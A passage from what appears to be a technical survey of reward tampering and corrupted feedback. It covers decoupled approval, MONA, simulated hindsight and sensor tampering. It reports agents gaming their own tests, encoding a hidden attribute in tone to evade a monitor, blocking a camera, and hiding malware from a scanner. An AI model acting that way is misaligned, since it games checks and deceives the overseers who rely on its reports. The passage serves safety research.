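Farquhar and colleagues also tried a scheme they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. One language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a second model, which did not change during training, made the loan decisions. The first model was approved according to how those decisions turned out. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model picked this up. Keeping the second model fixed stopped the two from adapting to each other, but the first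 model could still learn to exploit the second because its approval depended on the outcomes.

Current-reward evaluation has also advanced beyond its early gridworld tests. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts it for agents that learn by trial and error. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores the two resulting policies using its current estimates of reward and value. If learning from the experience would lower the score, the agent discards it. An agent can therefore discover a way to tamper by chance without learning to repeat it.

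Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds, including a version of the rocks-and-diamonds task, and in three simulated robot tasks. Over ten runs per task, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited flaws in the reward. The method needs some initial experience free of reward hacking, so that the agent's first estimates reflect the intended task. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the flaw. In the gridworlds, random exploration soon found it, so they had to begin training in a version of each world where the exploit was impossible.

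## Corruption that depends on the question asked

The proofs for decoupled approval assume that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. In the personal assistant example, a user who is hooked on a game may start giving the game higher scores while judging everything else as before.

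Even when corruption varies with the query, one can work out what a decoupled agent learns. Let $\bar{d}(s,k)$ be the average feedback that the agent observes when it asks about action $k$ in state $s$:

$$\bar{d}(s,k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[c(s', k, \delta(s,k))\big].$$

The average covers the actions that the agent might take in $s$ and the states they might lead to. Because the agent chooses the action it takes independently of its query, the expected DA-PG update equals that of an ordinary policy-gradient agent with approval scores $\bar{d}$. Corruption therefore misleads the agent only if it changes the gaps between the averages for different queries.

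### Noise, lost signals and false incentives

In the two-action problem from earlier, the true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. The agent takes the bad action with probability $p$, and doing so corrupts the next answer in one of four ways.

| Effect of taking the bad action | Average score, good action | Average score, bad action | Lead of the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
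| Adds 10 to any answer | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ | $1$ |
| Sets any answer to the maximum of 5 | $1 + 4p$ | $5p$ | $1 - p$ |
| Brings in an evaluator with the opposite preferences | $1 - p$ | $p$ | $1 - 2p$ |
| Adds 10 only to answers about the bad action | $1$ | $10p$ | $1 - 10p$ |

An equal bonus for every answer only adds noise. A score stuck at its maximum is worse, because it removes the difference between the two actions whenever the agent has tampered. The good action still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks as tampering becomes more common. Partial saturation can likewise hide a preference without reversing it. If a happy user adds two points to every score on a five-point scale, a 2 becomes a 4, but a 4 and a 5 both become 5.

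Kumar and colleagues mention a more drastic case, in which an agent permanently replaces the system that collects user ratings with one that always returns the maximum. A decoupled agent gains nothing from this, but if it makes the replacement by accident, it can't learn anything more. Unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the agent's policy may even drift at random, because each maximum score reinforces whichever action the agent asked about.

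A replacement evaluator with its own preferences gives the agent a false incentive. If the replacement is temporary and has the opposite preferences, the agent learns the wrong action once it tampers more than half the time. If the replacement is permanent, the agent learns the new evaluator's preferences as faithfully as it would have learned the original's. Decoupling prevents an action from affecting its own score, but it doesn't ensure that the scores come from the original evaluator.

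Developers can correct for random errors if they know how often these occur. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for an automatic judge that looks at images and decides whether an agent has completed its task. If the judge passes a fraction $e_0$ of failures and rejects a fraction $e_1$ of successes, one can replace its verdict $\tilde{r}$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, with

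$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_0}{1 - e_0 - e_1}.$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With $e_0 = 0.1$ and $e_1 = 0.2$, for example, a pass counts as about 1.29 and a rejection as about −0.14. The correction works only while the error rates stay as measured. If the agent finds a kind of failure that the judge usually passes, the average reward for that kind of failure rises above 0, which gives the agent an incentive to fail in that way.

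### The tipping point for self-aggrandising actions

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues used "self-aggrandising" for a corrupt state that appears far better than it is. Uesato and colleagues apply the word to actions that, when taken, raise the feedback on queries about themselves. The assistant's game is self-aggrandising if an evening of playing it raises the user's score for the game and for nothing else.

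The last row of the table describes such an action. With coupled approval, the agent asks about the bad action only after taking it, so the action scores 10 against 1 and the agent favours it from the start. With decoupled approval, the bad action gets the bonus only when the agent takes it and asks about it in the same step. Its average score is $10p$, which exceeds 1 once $p$ is above 0.1.

This makes $p = 0.1$ a tipping point. If a single parameter controls the policy, as in the earlier example, the expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)(10p-1)$. On average, an agent that takes the bad action 5% of the time will learn to take it less often, which lowers the average bonus, while an agent that takes it 20% of the time will learn to take it more often, which raises the bonus further. In general, if the good action is better by $g$ and the bonus is $b$, the tipping point is $g/b$. A bonus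 of 100 would lower it to 1%, while with a bonus smaller than 1 the agent would never learn, on average, to take the bad action more often.

The starting policy therefore matters much more than it does under the additive assumption. An agent that starts by choosing between the two actions at random takes the bad one 50% of the time, which is far above the tipping point, so decoupling will only slow its progress towards tampering. If the bad action is one of a hundred equally likely actions, the agent starts at 1%, and decoupling works as intended. Developers can also lower the starting rate by first training the agent on examples of good behaviour, or by blocking known forms of tampering early in training. These safeguards can be temporary, provided that the agent has learned to avoid the action before they end.

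Uesato and colleagues conjecture that a weaker guarantee may hold. If the agent is unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandising action at each step, its updates might point in the right direction with high probability. They suspect this explains why decoupling worked in REALab, where the additive assumption need not hold, but they leave the proof to future work.

In the example, at $p = 0.05$, the agent takes the bad action and asks about it in the same step about once in 400 steps. Each such coincidence moves the policy as far towards tampering as 190 queries about the good action move it away. There are about 380 of those queries in 400 steps, so the average update is still away from tampering. But with a learning rate of 0.1, one coincidence raises $p$ from 5% to above the tipping point of 10%. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take about eight in quick succession. A guarantee therefore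 has to limit the size of the updates as well as the probability of tampering, and it has to cover all of training, because an agent that crosses the tipping point is likely to keep going.

The example also assumes that the bonus lasts for only one step. Suppose instead that each evening of gaming makes the user overrate the game for 20 steps. The 10% threshold then applies to the fraction of time she is under the game's influence, which is $1-(1-p)^{20}$ if the agent suggests the game with probability $p$ at each step. This fraction exceeds 10% once $p$ is above about 0.5%, so the tipping point is about twenty times lower than before. If the influence is permanent, one evening may be enough to reach the tipping point.

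No REALab experiment tested this kind of lasting persuasion, because the registers cannot permanently raise the feedback for particular actions, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the judged answers skew the data

Language models can produce a similar bonus without anyone changing the evaluator's mind. Developers often train these models on comparisons. An evaluator picks the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Each comparison records which answer the evaluator picked but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a 7-billion-parameter model to exploit this. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse answer that did not.

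A second language model, acting as the evaluator, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, because the keyword had often appeared in the better answer. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. When people ranked the answers instead, the keyword was again far more common in the ones they preferred.

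Decoupling would not help here, because the distortion comes from the answers being judged, not from anything else the model does. Using an evaluator that has not been tampered with is not enough either. When Hahm and colleagues generated several answers and kept the one that an independent, unbiased reward model scored highest, the keyword still became more common, because the better answers contained it. The same selection method, with reward models trained on skewed comparisons, also amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and statements favouring the model's own preservation. The experiment shows that training can amplify a bias that is correlated with quality, but it does not show how often models would develop this correlation without being trained to.

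### When the evaluator has changed for good

Suppose a user would once have scored an evening of gaming at 2 and a walk at 4. After a month with the assistant, she scores the gaming at 5 and the walk still at 4. A corrupt feedback MDP can describe this in two ways.

One can say that her true score for the game is still 2 and that corruption adds 3 to it. The corruption then depends on the query, so the proofs do not apply. Alternatively, one can treat her new opinion as part of the new state. In that state her true score for the game is 5 and there is no corruption, so the proofs apply and guarantee that the assistant will learn to recommend the game.

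Both descriptions predict the same feedback and the same behaviour from the agent, and differ only in whether the result counts as success. No theorem about the algorithm can settle this, because the true feedback is an assumption of any such theorem. Kumar and colleagues choose the first description for their assistant by defining true reward through the preferences the user had before any manipulation. That seems right for an addictive game but wrong if the assistant taught her to cook and she now enjoys vegetables. The cooking case raises the separate question of which of a person's values should count.

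Measuring tampering in experiments involves the same choice. Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to tell whether an agent tampered with a register or merely failed to keep it working, so they recommend comparing the agent with a baseline.

The damage also depends on what the agent can observe. If the assistant could tell whether its user was hooked, it could learn separate scores for each condition, and her inflated scores would mostly affect its behaviour while she was hooked. An assistant that cannot tell will pool her answers. The scores she gives while hooked will then also make it more likely to suggest the game to her when she is not hooked, or to other users who have never played.

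### Judging later and in batches

Uesato and colleagues point out that a decoupled evaluator can answer queries when it suits her, because the agent does not wait for her approval before acting. In their proofs, however, the corruption comes from the state right after the query. If she answers hours later, the corruption comes from the state at that time, which depends on everything the agent has done since it asked.

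The delay does no harm in itself if the assistant's behaviour in the meantime does not depend on which action it asked about. The corruption is then still independent of the query, and an equal bonus still cancels. But an assistant that remembers its query can act on it. If it asks about the game in the morning, it might show the user clips of the game all afternoon, so that queries about the game score higher than queries about walks. Training reinforces only the queried actions, so it gives no direct credit to showing the clips. It does still reinforce the game, which an immediate answer would have prevented. Developers can avoid this by keeping pending queries out of the assistant's memory.

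Judging queries in batches can even prevent a wrong ranking. In the earlier example with two phases of training, the bad action scored higher because most queries about it fell in the phase when tampering was common. If the evaluator had saved the queries from both phases and judged them in one sitting, every answer would have had the same offset, and the good action would have scored higher by 1, the true difference.

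Having the user judge the whole batch in one sitting is risky if the corruption depends on the query. If she happens to be hooked on the game that evening, every query about it receives the bonus, and the whole batch favours it by 10 to 1. Splitting the batch between several randomly chosen evenings makes this less likely, but brings back some variation in the offset. Batching also only delays the agent's influence on the user, because the agent will act on what it has learned from one batch before she judges the next.

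### Adding information from elsewhere

A persuaded user cannot reveal her own bias, so correcting it requires information from somewhere else. The most direct source is an evaluator the agent cannot influence, such as someone in a laboratory who reads descriptions of proposed actions. If developers send her a random half of all queries and average all the answers, the tipping point in the self-aggrandising example rises only from 10% to 20%. They would have to send her 90% of the queries to remove the tipping point. If they instead ask three evaluators the same question and take the middle score, one persuaded evaluator who gives a 10 has no effect when the other two give 0.

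This is the majority vote from the 2017 theorem, so it fails if most of the evaluators are corrupt. That could happen here, because a game that hooks one user may well hook the others. Everitt and colleagues therefore favour combining different kinds of source. They note that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories, and their parents' judgements, sources that are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

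An agent that learns by watching people act can still misjudge what they want. In one example, an agent tries to learn which of two rooms a person prefers, but in the second room it always sees her choose to stay. She may prefer that room but manage to stay only half the time. Or the agent's sensor may be faulty there, and she may be trying to leave but succeeding only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers faulty sensors unlikely, it concludes that she likes the second room and stays there forever, even if she hates it. An observation about the second room made from somewhere else would have distinguished the two explanations.

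Some methods try to detect corruption without an outside check. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) has a learner estimate the reliability of its own feedback, and reports higher and more stable returns than the same algorithm achieves without this step. One of its tests corrupts rewards only in a certain region of states, replacing them with random values 30% of the time. The learner can notice these values because they tend to be erratic. A steady bonus for one kind of action might look just like a real reward, and the 2017 impossibility theorem shows that no general method can distinguish the two using the feedback alone.

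When no further information is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less hard, through quantilisation. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of always going to the state with the highest. It loses at most about 6% of the available reward in the long run if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful, and it can reach any state and stay there. Under the same conditions, an agent that pursues the highest observed reward can lose nearly all of the available reward, because the highest observed reward may well be corrupt.

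### Diagnosing a corrupted channel from one verified record

An agent also has to use the extra information correctly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models could do so in a very simple written game. In each round, one of two options earns a point and the other earns nothing, and a source reports the results. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither.

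If the reports flip, the payouts may have swapped or the source may have started lying, and the reports alone cannot show which. Nik Khah then added one verified record, which compares the real result of one later round with the source's report. Because a source that starts lying in this game lies in every later round, a match proves the source is honest and a mismatch proves it is lying.

He built 64 versions of the game and wrote each in four styles. With several control conditions and a second question, this came to 10,240 prompts per model. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first. The table shows how often the models correctly judged whether the source was honest.

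| Model | Source lying | Source honest, payouts unchanged | Source honest, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

The models almost always caught a lying source but often accused an honest one of lying. The 72B model accused honest sources 38% of the time even when nothing in the game had changed. It got every one of these cases right when the prompt stated the answer, so it was not misreading the prompt. The figures for swapped payouts are less reliable, because the 72B model and Llama made more mistakes there even when given the answer (11% and 26%). Llama's figure for unchanged payouts is also doubtful, because adding a record that matched the source's report lowered its accuracy from 96% to 71% even when the prompt stated the answer.

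Details that had nothing to do with honesty affected the verdicts. The Qwen models cleared an honest source 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record concerned the sixth round instead of the fifth. For Llama, the rate changed by 21 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". Neither detail changed the verdict on a lying source by more than 4 points. A reminder that payouts swapped about as often as sources began lying did not noticeably help.

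The models also failed to act on correct verdicts. The second question asked which of two new options paid, with only the source's reports as evidence. In histories where the Qwen models had correctly identified the source as lying, they still took its report at face value more than 80% of the time. Llama acted on its verdict more often, but in less than half of the cases.

All three models date from 2024 and had no chance to reason, so current models may do much better. The errors would still matter in a feedback system, because an agent that wrongly accuses an honest evaluator may discard the corrections it most needs, particularly when the evaluator's scores have changed in response to new circumstances. In this game, developers could avoid the problem entirely by comparing the two numbers with one line of ordinary code.

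Self-aggrandising actions would make the check harder even for code that never made a mistake. In Nik Khah's game, one record is enough to tell whether a source is lying, because a lying source lies about everything. But a user who overrates only the game would pass any number of checks on her scores for walks and dentist's appointments. The verified records have to cover the actions whose scores are corrupt, while the corruption is present, and developers may not know in advance which actions or times those are.

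## What the evaluator has to foresee

Decoupled approval trains an agent to take the actions its evaluator expects to turn out well, so it works only if her expectations are right. Uesato and colleagues assume that she knows the environment well enough that the action she scores highest has the best long-run results. The simulated evaluator in REALab met this condition, but a human evaluator has to predict those results.

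Suppose that her score for each action estimates the total discounted reward that would follow if the agent acted ideally from then on, and that no score is wrong by more than ε. An action can then receive the highest score only if its true value is within 2ε of the best, because at worst she overrates it by ε and underrates the best action by ε. The agent can lose this much at every step, so its total loss is at most

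$$2\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ at 0.9 and errors of up to half a point, the agent could lose 10 points. Random errors average out over many queries, but systematic errors, such as trusting every well-known brand, do not.

### Judging before and after the outcome

An evaluator who waits can replace some of her predictions with observations. Liang and colleagues calculate how much this helps. If she sees what happens over the next $N$ steps, her estimate of the difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

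$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the calculation takes for granted that the agent has altered neither the outcomes nor her opinion of them while she waited.

Decoupled approval removes even the first of these observations. Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant table and clicks a link. With coupled approval, before scoring the click, the user can see whether it opened the booking form. With decoupled approval, she scores a click that the assistant didn't make, while the screen shows the result of a different one. Waiting doesn't help, because everything that happens later follows from the action the assistant took. She can draw on other occasions when it took similar actions,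 but the assistant may have influenced what she saw then too.

Discussing a method he developed with Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah recommends that people overseeing a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, mainly to prevent careless mistakes. To combine this with decoupling, developers could try the queried click on a separate copy of the machine. They can't do this for actions whose results depend on how a person reacts.

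### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

The method is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It keeps the myopia and the far-sighted approval of Uesato's design but drops the decoupling, so the evaluator judges the action that the agent takes. Instead of adding up future rewards, a MONA agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

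Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The estimate must not depend on the action's actual effects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training favours a step only if it brings immediate reward or the evaluator can see why it would help.

Farquhar and colleagues express the benefit as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. In an ordinary agent's diagram, arrows lead from its action through every later state to later rewards. The agent optimises all of those rewards, so it has a control incentive on them and on the states that lead to them. A MONA agent doesn't optimise later rewards, so no path leads from its action through a later state to anything it optimises. It has a control incentive only on the state its action directly causes, the immediate reward, and the approval.

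The approval remains on this list, so the agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is. If the action can reach the feedback channel, the agent can also gain by corrupting the score directly, as the coupled-approval agents in REALab did. MONA removes the incentive to prepare such opportunities in advance. Farquhar and colleagues call such preparation multi-step reward hacking and define it as a strategy that earns a high return in an undesired way and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

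Removing the incentive does not rule out the behaviour. Each step of a harmful plan may happen to look good to the evaluator, or the agent may have aims that did not come from the reward. A longer horizon generally brings more reward, but there are exceptions. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

### Writing one's own tests

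Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks with two steps. Both methods received the same scores at each step, and the only difference was whether the score for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model, which did not change during training, graded the tests. A test earned full marks if its input was valid and its expected output correct, whether or not it covered a difficult case. The code's score was the fraction of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The task used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

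After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Being eight characters shorter than a correct program raised its reward by 0.016 points. Later the agent settled on programs that always returned the same constant. The MONA agent submitted a program that did sort the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less observed reward but did better on tests that the agents had not written.

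The grader gave MONA agents no incentive to write thorough tests either. They presumably wrote varied tests because the model already tended to, and training did not push them towards easy ones. The setting is also somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

### Hiding a fact from a monitor

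In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

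The agent trained with ordinary RL exceeded this limit, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary called her finances sound when the application described her as Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when it described her as English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4.

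The monitor probably did not cause the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suggest the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

Another test checked whether the hack involved two coordinated steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions were almost as successful as the agent's, so the summaries were exploiting reactions the model already had. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to read its own signals.

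### Blocking the camera

The third setting is Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and then collect reward for two boxes instead of one. The original version has 16 squares and lasts at most 50 moves. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes therefore earns at least 1.5 points, even if it uses every move, which is more than it could earn for one box.

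Because this world is small, Farquhar and colleagues could vary how far ahead the agent looked and how accurate the approval was. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval had random errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead without finding the hack. In practice, developers will not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

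Approval also affects safety and competence differently. Agents trained without approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but they hacked less than agents with very inaccurate approval. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. MONA therefore keeps an agent from discovering the hack and also stops rewarding a hack the agent already knows.

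### When approval includes the outcome

These results depend on giving approval without using outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored loan summaries by the decisions a fixed model made from them, nationality reappeared in the summaries. They list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the evaluator scores an action | How a hack can still earn approval |
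|---|---|
| She predicts how well she could finish the task after it | The agent misleads her about the action |
| She predicts how well the agent could finish the task after it | The agent misleads her about the action |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high reward but doesn't mention that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself and scores the result | The action nudges her into completing a hack without noticing |
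| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The simulation reproduces the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Any hack works, as in ordinary RL |

The fixed loan model belongs in the fourth row, with the model in the evaluator's place. The main experiments used the second method. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good step even when they could not have followed it up themselves.

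Scores for individual steps are not necessarily approval in this sense. As tasks grow longer, a single reward at the end gives less information about each step, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes step-level supervision as a central technical problem for the field. *TRCA* (2026) explains that automatic methods often produce these scores by rerunning a task many times from an intermediate step. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead works backwards from the finished task. Both approaches derive the scores from outcomes, so they bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove. Scores that people give without seeing outcomes are not enough on their own either, because the agent must also ignore the scores of later steps. In the loan and programming tasks, agents trained with ordinary RL received the same step scores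 as MONA agents and still learned to hack.

Heath began to test less ideal forms of approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. This requires examples already labelled as hacks, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the evaluator doesn't need to recognise hacks. The agents did not hack, but they seldom completed the task, and an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations had only one training run. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a learned evaluator can be both safe and useful.

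### Simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues take the opposite approach and show the evaluator an outcome, though a simulated one. They distinguish two ways to value a conversation between a customer and a shopping adviser. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ her expected benefit, given what she will do next.

$$\text{Foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad \text{Hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

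In the foresight value, $b(z)$ is what the customer believes about the world, which the adviser can change by making false claims. In the hindsight value, $P$ is what the simulator predicts. Her state of mind affects both values because it determines what she buys, but it determines the expected outcome only in the foresight value. If the adviser falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may buy it, but the simulated television won't have 8K resolution.

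The separation holds because the simulator doesn't read the conversation. It may be inaccurate, but the adviser can't bias it in its own favour. Liang and colleagues even used the adviser's own model as the simulator. They scored buying nothing as 0, a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. Advisers trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71. Those trained on simulated outcomes averaged 0.18 with a large simulator and 0.12 with the adviser's own model.

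A study with 200 people gave similar results. Each participant had a requirement to meet and asked an adviser about products by choosing from fixed questions with prepared answers.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
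| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little the immediate ratings revealed. Participants liked both advisers about equally until they found out what they had bought.

In a shop, it is easy to keep the outcome out of the agent's reach, because a product's features don't depend on what anyone says about it. For many other agents, the outcome is the effect of something they produce, such as a program or a treatment plan. A simulator has to read the program to predict what it will do, so an agent could learn to write programs whose faults the simulator misses. Liang and colleagues note that more complex tasks may need simulations that respond to the user's interactions, which would also make it harder to keep the outcome out of the agent's reach.

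Even with hindsight, an evaluator may also not know what would have happened under a different choice. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could still give a high rating to an adviser that had talked them out of a good purchase. The researchers also tested a version that revealed all the outcomes, which avoids this problem when a simulator can supply them.

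Farquhar and colleagues regard flattering or misleading a customer as a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. For future systems more capable than people, they prefer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and handle these hacks in other ways, such as giving evaluators better help. Using outcomes helped in the shopping task but hurt in the loan task because the outcome scores differed in quality. In the shop, the score measured whether the customer got what she needed, so showing her the outcome corrected her predictions. In the loan task, the score rewarded decisions based on nationality, so using it taught the agent to pass along applicants' nationality. Hindsight therefore helps when people can measure the outcome they care about and the agent cannot distort that measurement.

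### The labour of judging

Approval also requires many more judgements than scoring each task once at the end. *TRCA* notes that training a model on human judgements to score steps requires step-by-step labels on a large scale. Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 computer tasks of 200 clicks each. At ten seconds per click, scoring every click would take more than 5,500 hours. Shah suggests making each action much larger, perhaps a hundred clicks. Scoring the resulting 20,000 actions would take about 330 hours at a minute each.

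Larger actions can also be easier to judge, but myopia can't prevent a hack that fits within one of them. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest action that the evaluator can judge accurately, as long as it is well below the size at which one action could do unacceptable harm. For a highly capable agent, nobody knows where that limit lies, and the safe size may be too small to be practical. Decoupling would give some protection within large actions, but the evaluator would have to imagine, say, a hundred clicks that the agent never made.

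Occasional mistakes may matter less than they do in the worst-case calculation. Shah gives the example of an overseer who carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. At the next step she can see where the agent is and approve going back, so the mistake only makes the agent slightly inefficient. This kind of correction works for mistakes that are visible and reversible.

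Other AI systems could do much of the judging. One proposal in the discussion with Farquhar and colleagues has two models argue about which of two next steps for the agent is better, until a person is convinced. A third model learns to imitate the person's verdicts, and its scores train the agent. The person would mark down a step she can't follow, even a correct one, and prefer several smaller steps to the same conclusion. The debaters could point out, for example, that an impressive step only repeats something from far earlier in the agent's reasoning. The proposal assumes the person and her assistants are hard to mislead, which becomes less certain as the agent's reasoning gets longer and its abilities grow.

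An agent could also explain its actions before the evaluator scores them. The explanation may help her approve a good idea that she would not have understood alone, but it gives the agent another opportunity to persuade her to approve a bad one.

### Good strategies that nobody recognises

Even patient evaluators with good assistance will reject some actions that would have worked. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. A program trained on approval would probably not have learned that move. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a surprising plan with a high reward could be a discovery or a hack, and the evaluator may be unable to tell which.

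A MONA agent can still do better than the people who train it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will perform at least as well as the expert. The agent compares actions by the results they would lead to if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the agent never has to do worse, and it improves wherever another action leads to a better result. But an unusual move will receive a low score if it works only with a follow-up that the expert would not find. If the evaluator could foresee the results of ideal play instead, the agent would learn an optimal policy.

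How much performance people would give up in practice is unclear. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings in which ordinary RL was likely to lead to reward hacking, which favours MONA, and in early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, also acknowledges some loss of performance and warns that a very capable agent could still exploit approval. But it suggests that evaluators might give good approval feedback even to systems with superhuman abilities.

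Farquhar and colleagues recommend trying better monitoring first for systems whose mistakes people can still detect and correct. But ordinary RL may teach an agent to evade a monitor, as it did with the detector in REALab. For example, an agent that sends ransomware might learn to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because the evaluator would see compressing the file as no more useful than sending it uncompressed, even if she had never thought of compression as a way to hide code.

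## Learned reward models and deceived sensors

An agent using current-reward evaluation has to predict the states its actions would lead to and score those states with its current reward function. Both steps were easy in the rocks-and-diamonds room, where fixed rules determine the result of every move and the reward function only counts objects. They would be much harder for a robot that cleans kitchens. Nobody can write a formula for a clean kitchen, so the robot's reward function would probably be a neural network trained to score camera images. A second network would be trained to predict what the camera will show after each action.

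Both networks make mistakes, and the robot may gain by exploiting them. It may also gain by changing what the camera sees without cleaning anything.

### Fooling an unchanged reward function

Suppose the robot considers taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera. It predicts that the camera will show a clean kitchen, and its current reward function gives that image a high score. The plan doesn't change the reward function, so current-reward evaluation gives the robot no reason to reject it. This is input tampering, as is blocking the camera in MONA's Camera Dropbox task.

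Everitt and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2021 with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds room. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond that stays in its view wherever it goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area. A current-reward agent that scores predicted views would choose the same plan.

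In symbols, the observation at time $t$ is

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensors respond to it. Input tampering pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range that the designers intended. One might hope to repeat the trick that works for reward functions and have the agent score what its present, unobstructed camera would show in each future state. But a reward function is a program that the agent can run on any image it likes. A camera takes the world itself as its input, so the agent would have to work out what an unobstructed view of the future kitchen would look like.

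An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see what it is doing. It loses this reason if the reward function has its own camera.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an abstract version of the taped photograph. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a short program. The world produces an observation, the program rewrites it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program leaves observations unchanged.

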